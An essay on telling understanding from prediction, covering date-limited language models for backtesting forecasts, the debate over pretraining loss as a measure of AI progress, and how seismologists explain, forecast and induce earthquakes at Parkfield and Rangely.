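Testing forecasts on future events is slow, and a season of Metaculus yields only about a hundred questions that both people and bots have answered. Researchers would like to use past events instead, since thousands of outcomes are already known, but a language model may already have access to the answers. Developers' stated training cut-off dates are often estimates, later stages of training can add newer facts, and a search engine that is supposed to return only old pages may return a new one.

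The thorough way to keep later events out of a model's training data is to train it from scratch on texts written before a chosen day. In 2025 the economists Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu did this for a series of years and used the models to predict the next day's share prices from financial news. The models did about as well as a Llama model trained on a much wider range of text, which suggests that Llama's apparent skill at this task didn't come mainly from later texts in its training data. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have gone further back with models called Ranke-4B, trained only on texts written up to, for example, 1913 or 1929. One can ask the 1913 model, whose training data contains nothing about the First World War, how likely a European war is.

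These models are weak because much less text survives from before 1913 than people now write in a short time. Later knowledge can also get into their training data through a misdated book or a modern editor's introduction. Because the models are weak, a bad forecast from one of them tells us little, but a good one could tell us a lot. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on what physicists knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Failure would hardly count against the model, since nearly every physicist of the time would have failed too. If it succeeded, it couldn't be recalling the theory, and it would have made the kind of new claim about the world that Douglas wants explanations to produce.

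### Text-prediction loss as a general yardstick

Language models also forecast the next token, and developers already score those forecasts. The average penalty per token is called the loss, or log-perplexity. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a shared measure of progress in AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. He calls the predictor a compressor. The two are equivalent because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so better prediction means a smaller file.

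OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the three models gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then.

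Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective story to explain why predicting the next token might require understanding. The last page names the murderer, and to predict the name, a reader has to have followed the plot. But the name is only one token. If the story has 100,000 tokens and a model raises its probability for the right name from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss on the story falls by ln 9/100,000, or about 0.00002. OpenAI's loss has lately been falling by about 600 times that much every month. Nearly all of the loss comes from ordinary tokens, so you can't tell from the average whether a model has improved at following plots or at placing commas.

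A model's average loss is the unpredictability of the text itself plus the model's shortfall from the best possible predictor, much as the Brier score includes the uncertainty of the questions. The text's unpredictability is therefore the lowest average loss any model can reach. Nobody knows that minimum for OpenAI's code, so nobody can say how close a loss of 0.76 is to it.

Two weeks after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its own loss curve with a reply by its chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. It leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code and gets rewarded for success. The figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026)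 gives them, set loss beside an index of general ability:

| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than the other three models, but o1 and o3 were more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

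Pachocki wants companies to promise not to pass a set loss until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's other objections are to using loss as a limit in this way. A company can shift its figure by changing the mix of training text or the format of the test. A cap on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. And each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

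Mowshowitz (2026) broadly welcomes the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but he adds a technical worry. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and the published curve may not account for the change. If a new method cuts the same text into a tenth fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11 per cent even though the model predicts the text just as well. He also notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although what the models could do improved enormously in the almost three years between them.

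None of this shows that predicting text is unrelated to understanding. Raschka (2026), a researcher who writes textbooks on language models, thinks in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model use it. On that view, o1 knew no more than GPT-4o but used its knowledge better, and loss measures only part of a model's ability. The dispute about the orbit-predicting network was similar, with one camp looking at what the network contained and the other at what it did with it. As a measure of understanding, though, loss has a drawback that the Brier score doesn't. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. We can extrapolate the loss curve, but we don't know what abilities a model will have at the next point on it.

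### Telling a knowing poor forecaster from an ignorant one

A forecaster with a bad score can still give evidence that she knows her subject by giving an accurate spread of outcomes instead of a single guess, as the ecologist does for year 100. Tetlock's hedgehogs fail this test badly. Passing it isn't enough, however, because Anna passes just by counting. Spreads for conditions that the record doesn't contain, such as the ecologist's food shortage, are better evidence of understanding.

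She can also correctly explain how far ahead she can forecast, as the ecologist does when she works out how much further better measurements would let her forecast. A forecaster who only has a poor record can't work this out, and will probably promise too much from better data.

The best sign, I would argue on the evidence of these cases, is missing.

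## Earthquakes as a domain understood better than it is predicted

No scientist has predicted a major earthquake, according to the United States Geological Survey, which does not expect to learn how in the foreseeable future. It defines a prediction as one that gives the date and time, the place and the magnitude. Seismologists call a statement of probabilities a forecast, though in Douglas's sense both are predictions. They can still explain why earthquakes happen where they do and estimate how often they will happen. In one Colorado oil field, they stopped and restarted a series of small earthquakes by changing the water pressure underground.

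### Why earthquakes happen where they do

The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move a few centimetres a year, and most earthquakes happen where plates meet. At the San Andreas fault in California, the Pacific plate moves past the North American plate. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, explain that below a depth of 10 to 20 kilometres the plates slide steadily, at about 3.5 centimetres a year. Nearer the surface, friction holds parts of the fault still. The plates keep moving, so the rock on either side bends and stores energy until the fault slips and catches up all at once.

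This also explains why stretches of the same fault behave differently. Northwest of the village of Parkfield, the fault creeps and little strain builds up. Small shocks are frequent there, but none as large as magnitude 6 is known. Further southeast, the fault is stuck. It produces very few small shocks, and it last broke in the great earthquake of 1857. Judging the danger by counting small shocks would therefore have identified the wrong stretch as the more dangerous one.

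### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield lies between the two, on a stuck patch about 25 kilometres long. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. The last two began at the same point and ruptured in the same direction, and a foreshock of magnitude 5.1 came 17 minutes before each.

Bakun and Lindh had a mechanism for this regularity. If the plates load the patch by 2.8 centimetres a year and each earthquake releases 60 centimetres of slip, the next is due after 60/2.8, or about 21 years. Their model allowed earthquakes to come early but not late. The 1934 earthquake came a decade early, and they suggested that a nearby shock two days before had triggered it. They left it out when they fitted a line to the other dates. This gave a date of January 1988, plus or minus 5.2 years, so they expected the next earthquake before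 1993.

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004 and broke the expected stretch, but the dense network of instruments around it recorded no obvious warning. Schorlemmer and Wiemer (2005), in *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area*, reported afterwards that the sizes of small earthquakes over the preceding decades had allowed an accurate forecast of the area that broke. The seismologists had been roughly right about the place and the size, but wrong about the date by nearly 17 years.

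Even their success is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction was so vague that an earthquake matching it was reasonably likely to happen by chance, according to *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*. Chance could also explain the delay, since if earthquakes struck Parkfield at random, with an average gap of 21.9 years, about 18 per cent of the gaps would last 38 years or more. The same paper reports that the idea behind the forecast, that each stretch of fault has its own characteristic earthquake, has failed comprehensive tests. Seismologists still use modified versions, but these have more adjustable parameters and so are harder to refute.

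Seismologists give several reasons why the timing of earthquakes is hard to predict. Susan Hough points out in *The Fault in Our Forecasts* that researchers can't choose when earthquakes happen. They have to test a prediction method on earthquakes that haven't happened yet, and damaging ones are rare in any one place. At Parkfield, researchers waited 19 years for one result.

Seismologists also can't easily measure the state of a fault. Raleigh, Healy and Bredehoeft (1976), in *An Experiment in Earthquake Control at Rangely, Colorado*, acknowledged that nobody knew the stress or the fluid pressure in the San Andreas fault at the depths where earthquakes start. Earthquakes elsewhere can affect a fault too. After a magnitude 6.7 earthquake struck 40 kilometres from Parkfield in 1983, Bakun and Lindh couldn't say how it would affect the next Parkfield earthquake.

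Once a fault starts to rupture, the size of the earthquake depends on where the rupture stops. Bakun and Lindh thought the next rupture at Parkfield might stop at a one-kilometre step in the fault, or break through it and reach magnitude 6.5 to 7. Better instruments might one day measure the stress on the fault, but knowing whether a rupture will break through a step may require more detail than anyone can collect.

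### What seismologists can forecast

Seismologists forecast rates much better than single events. In 1944 Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published a law that relates the number of earthquakes in a region to their size:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. If b is exactly 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should have about one of magnitude 6 or more, and 0.1 of magnitude 7 or more. The chance of at least one of magnitude 7 or more in a given year is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent.

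The answer depends strongly on b. Raleigh and colleagues found values of 0.81 and 0.96 for two clusters of small earthquakes in the same oil field. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, estimated 1.42 for the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains of Central Asia. With ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more, a b of 0.81 gives a 21 per cent yearly chance of a magnitude 7, and a b of 1.42 gives 1.4 per cent. Forecasters therefore need to measure b in the region they are forecasting.

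The calculation also assumes that earthquakes are independent, but one earthquake often triggers others. The standard model of this is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, in which earthquakes spread a little like infections:

current rate = background rate + the sum of the contributions of all past earthquakes

In ETAS, a past earthquake adds more to the expected rate of earthquakes the larger it was, and its contribution fades roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it occurred. Suppose a large earthquake sets off 100 aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more on the first day. By this rule, there will be about 10 on the tenth day and 1 on the hundredth. If the Gutenberg-Richter b-value is 1, about one in a thousand will reach magnitude 6. The chance of at least one aftershock that large is therefore about 9.5 per cent on the first day, 1 per cent on the tenth and 0.1 per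 cent on the hundredth. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that government agencies in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland use ETAS.

Seismologists compare such models by how much probability they gave to what happened, as Metaculus does with its bots. For two models, A and B, the usual measure is

gain per earthquake = average of ln(A's rate / B's rate) − (A's total − B's total) / number of earthquakes

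The first term uses the rates each model gave for the time and place of each earthquake, and the totals are the numbers of earthquakes each model forecast. If both models forecast the same total but A's rate was three times B's wherever an earthquake struck, A's gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. The totals keep a model from gaining just by raising its rates everywhere. If B's total was right and A doubled all of B's rates, A's gain is ln 2 − 1, or about −0.3.

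The strictest tests use forecasts that nobody can adjust afterwards. An international project, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, ran 27 models automatically in California from 2007 to 2018. The models produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, compares these forecasts with the 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more that followed. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (2023) reports preliminary results, in which most models forecast too many earthquakes, especially in quiet times, but were good at forecasting where they would occur.

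Stockman and colleagues ran a similar test of ETAS on past data for all of California. For each day, they simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times and checked whether the actual number of earthquakes was plausible given the simulations. ETAS passed on 95.8 per cent of days, and a perfect model would pass on about 95 per cent. But most days are quiet, and ETAS did badly on the busiest ones.

Success on past data can also mislead. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* evaluates models that had beaten a simple benchmark on past earthquakes. None did significantly better than the benchmark, whose rates never change, on the 40 target earthquakes from 2011 to 2020. A modest advantage could go undetected in such a small sample, but the earlier gains probably came partly from fitting the models to past data.

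### Earthquakes that people switched on and off

In the 1960s the US Army pumped waste fluid down a deep well near Denver, and earthquakes followed. After the Army stopped in 1966, they almost ceased. The favoured explanation was that fluid in a fault pushes its two sides apart and so reduces the friction between them. On this account, a fault slips when

shear stress = friction coefficient × (normal stress − fluid pressure)

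where the shear stress pushes the two sides past each other and the normal stress presses them together.

Raleigh and colleagues tested the explanation at the Rangely oil field in Colorado, where Chevron was already injecting water to force out oil. They measured the stress by cracking rock two kilometres down with high-pressure fluid, and measured the friction of rock samples in the laboratory. They calculated from a shear stress of 72 bars, a normal stress of 342 bars and a friction coefficient of 0.81 that earthquakes should start when the fluid pressure passed 257 bars (253 using these rounded figures). They published their original calculation in 1972, before they raised the pressure past the threshold and lowered it again.

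| Period | Fluid pressure near the wells (bars) | Earthquakes a month within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| October 1969 to November 1970 | 235, rising to 275 | 28 |
| The next six months | falling to 203 | about 1 |
| From late May 1971 | up to 265, later falling | fewer than 1 |
| October 1972 to January 1973 | 257, rising to 275 | 6 |
| January to April 1973 | about 280 | 26 |
| After 6 May 1973 | falling | 0 |

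The earthquakes stopped within a day of when the researchers began letting the water out in May 1973. Raleigh and colleagues could also rule out the steep differences in pressure across the oil field as the cause, because those would have made the fault slip in the opposite direction.

The 1971 line of the table fits badly, because the pressure reached 265 bars, above the 257-bar threshold, and there were almost no earthquakes. The true threshold may have been somewhat higher, or the pressure measured at one well may not have spread along the whole fault. The earthquakes' locations are also uncertain. Some appeared to lie a few hundred metres north of the high-pressure zone, though the researchers argued from a test explosion that their method placed events too far north. But the earthquakes started and stopped twice as the pressure changed, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the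 pressure had nothing to do with it.

Oil and gas companies have since repeated the experiment by accident. Physics Today's *Looking back at a one off attempt at earthquake control* attributes a large rise in earthquakes in the central and eastern United States to wastewater injection. In Oklahoma, which had one of the sharpest rises, regulators made companies inject less from 2015, and earthquakes declined over the following years. Low oil prices also reduced injection, so this was not a clean test of the regulations, but the friction account predicts fewer earthquakes whatever the reason for the cut.

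Raleigh and colleagues proposed drilling wells along the San Andreas fault and using them to release its strain in a series of magnitude 4.5 earthquakes. Operators would stop each earthquake at sections of the fault that they had strengthened by pumping fluid out. Nobody has tried this. The largest earthquakes at Rangely had a magnitude of 3.1, so the evidence that people can control a fault comes only from small earthquakes.

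### What machine learning has added

Developers of neural networks had reported good results in forecasting earthquakes, but Stockman and colleagues found that the usual benchmark was flawed. It left out Japanese data from November 2010 to December 2011, a period that includes the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake. It also alternated training and test periods, so a network could learn from events just after the period it was supposed to forecast. On Californian data from 1971 to 2021, split chronologically, none of the five networks tested outperformed ETAS.

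The networks did relatively well in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background rate. They did worst after large earthquakes, probably because they did not account for magnitude. Some also used only the last 20 or so earthquakes, whereas ETAS uses the whole record.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, improved on this by building ETAS into a network. On the 2016–17 earthquakes in central Italy, their model gave a higher likelihood than ETAS did to the timing of 55 to 58 per cent of target earthquakes, depending on the test period. It also had the best average timing score on five Californian catalogues. The advantage depended on the network's use of small earthquakes, down to about magnitude 1.2. When the researchers removed those below about 2.3, ETAS often did as well or better.

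Using the times and sizes of past earthquakes, their model did not forecast the magnitude of the next one better than the Gutenberg–Richter law, which gives only the overall proportions of large and small earthquakes. We would expect this if an earthquake's size depends on where the rupture happens to stop, although a model that also had data on the shape of the fault might do better.

Some gains disappear under closer examination. Alim reassessed his own neural model of weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir. When he gave a simple linear model a separate baseline for each area, the network's advantage shrank to 3.4 per cent on his measure of error, and all of it came from one of 4,420 area-weeks. Changing how the models represented uncertainty helped more. Under ETAS with the usual assumption of independence, the expected number of area-weeks with three or more earthquakes was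 0.72, but there were six. Adding a single parameter for extra variability raised the expected number to 4.45.

Machines still cannot reliably predict single earthquakes either. When *EPBench* (2025) treated the models' output as predictions of particular earthquakes, about 90 per cent of ETAS's alarms were false. Neural networks gave far fewer false alarms but caught few earthquakes. TechNews' *預測地震有曙光？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a study in which machine learning found unusual clustering and stress release in the weeks or months before some large earthquakes, though not before others. For a forecaster, it matters just as much how often the same pattern appears without a large earthquake following.

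If the gain in timing holds up on future earthquakes, it would show that small earthquakes carry information about larger ones that ETAS misses. Seismologists could then look for the pattern, as economists did when an algorithm showed them they had overlooked risk aversion. But the gain would not explain the pattern or show how pumping affects earthquakes. Even the best possible network trained on the Rangely earthquakes of 1969 and 1970 would have had only a record of about 28 a month, with no data on water pressure. It would have had no basis for forecasting a drop to one a month, which anyone who accepted the friction account would have expected. ETAS has the same limitation because, as the review *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026) points out, it does not monitor the state of the fault.

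### The tests side by side

A follower of Hempel can say that none of this separates understanding from prediction. Seismologists predicted how many earthquakes there would be, roughly where, and at what pressure they would start. They also can't explain what they can't predict, such as why Parkfield broke in 2004 instead of 1988. On this reading, earthquakes seem better understood than predicted only because people compare the field's best explanations with its hardest predictions.

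Most of this is right, and Woodward could accept it, since his account also requires correct predictions about interventions. But accepting it means giving up the argument that seismologists must understand earthquakes poorly because they can't predict single ones. At Rangely, they knew the stress, the friction and the pressure, and they could explain why the earthquakes started and stopped. They still could not have predicted the time or size of any of the 367 earthquakes near the wells in the first year. The sceptic has a stronger case about large natural earthquakes, because nobody has tested the friction account by controlling one.

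An AI system could take the same tests, and it should not have to pass one that every seismologist fails.

| Test | Result for seismology | What an AI system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a single event | Fails. The Parkfield earthquake came nearly 17 years after the expected date. | Give the time, place and magnitude of large earthquakes in advance, with few false alarms. Failure would put it level with seismologists. |
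| Forecasting rates | Passes for average numbers, places and the decay of aftershocks. Does badly on the busiest days. | Match ETAS on future earthquakes, including the sequences that follow the largest ones. |
| Predicting interventions | Passes at Rangely, with one awkward spell in 1971. Untested on large natural faults. | Calculate, before pumping starts at a new site, the pressure at which earthquakes will begin. |
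| Transfer to new faults | Mixed. Friction in laboratory samples gave roughly the right threshold for a real fault, but the characteristic-earthquake model failed wider tests. | Forecast well in a region missing from its training data, and say which quantities, such as b, someone must measure there first. |
| Explanation | Passes on why earthquakes happen where they do and why injection causes them. Cannot explain why Parkfield broke in 2004 and not in 1988. | Explain true findings from unpublished studies, doubt reversed ones, and admit that it cannot explain the date at Parkfield. |
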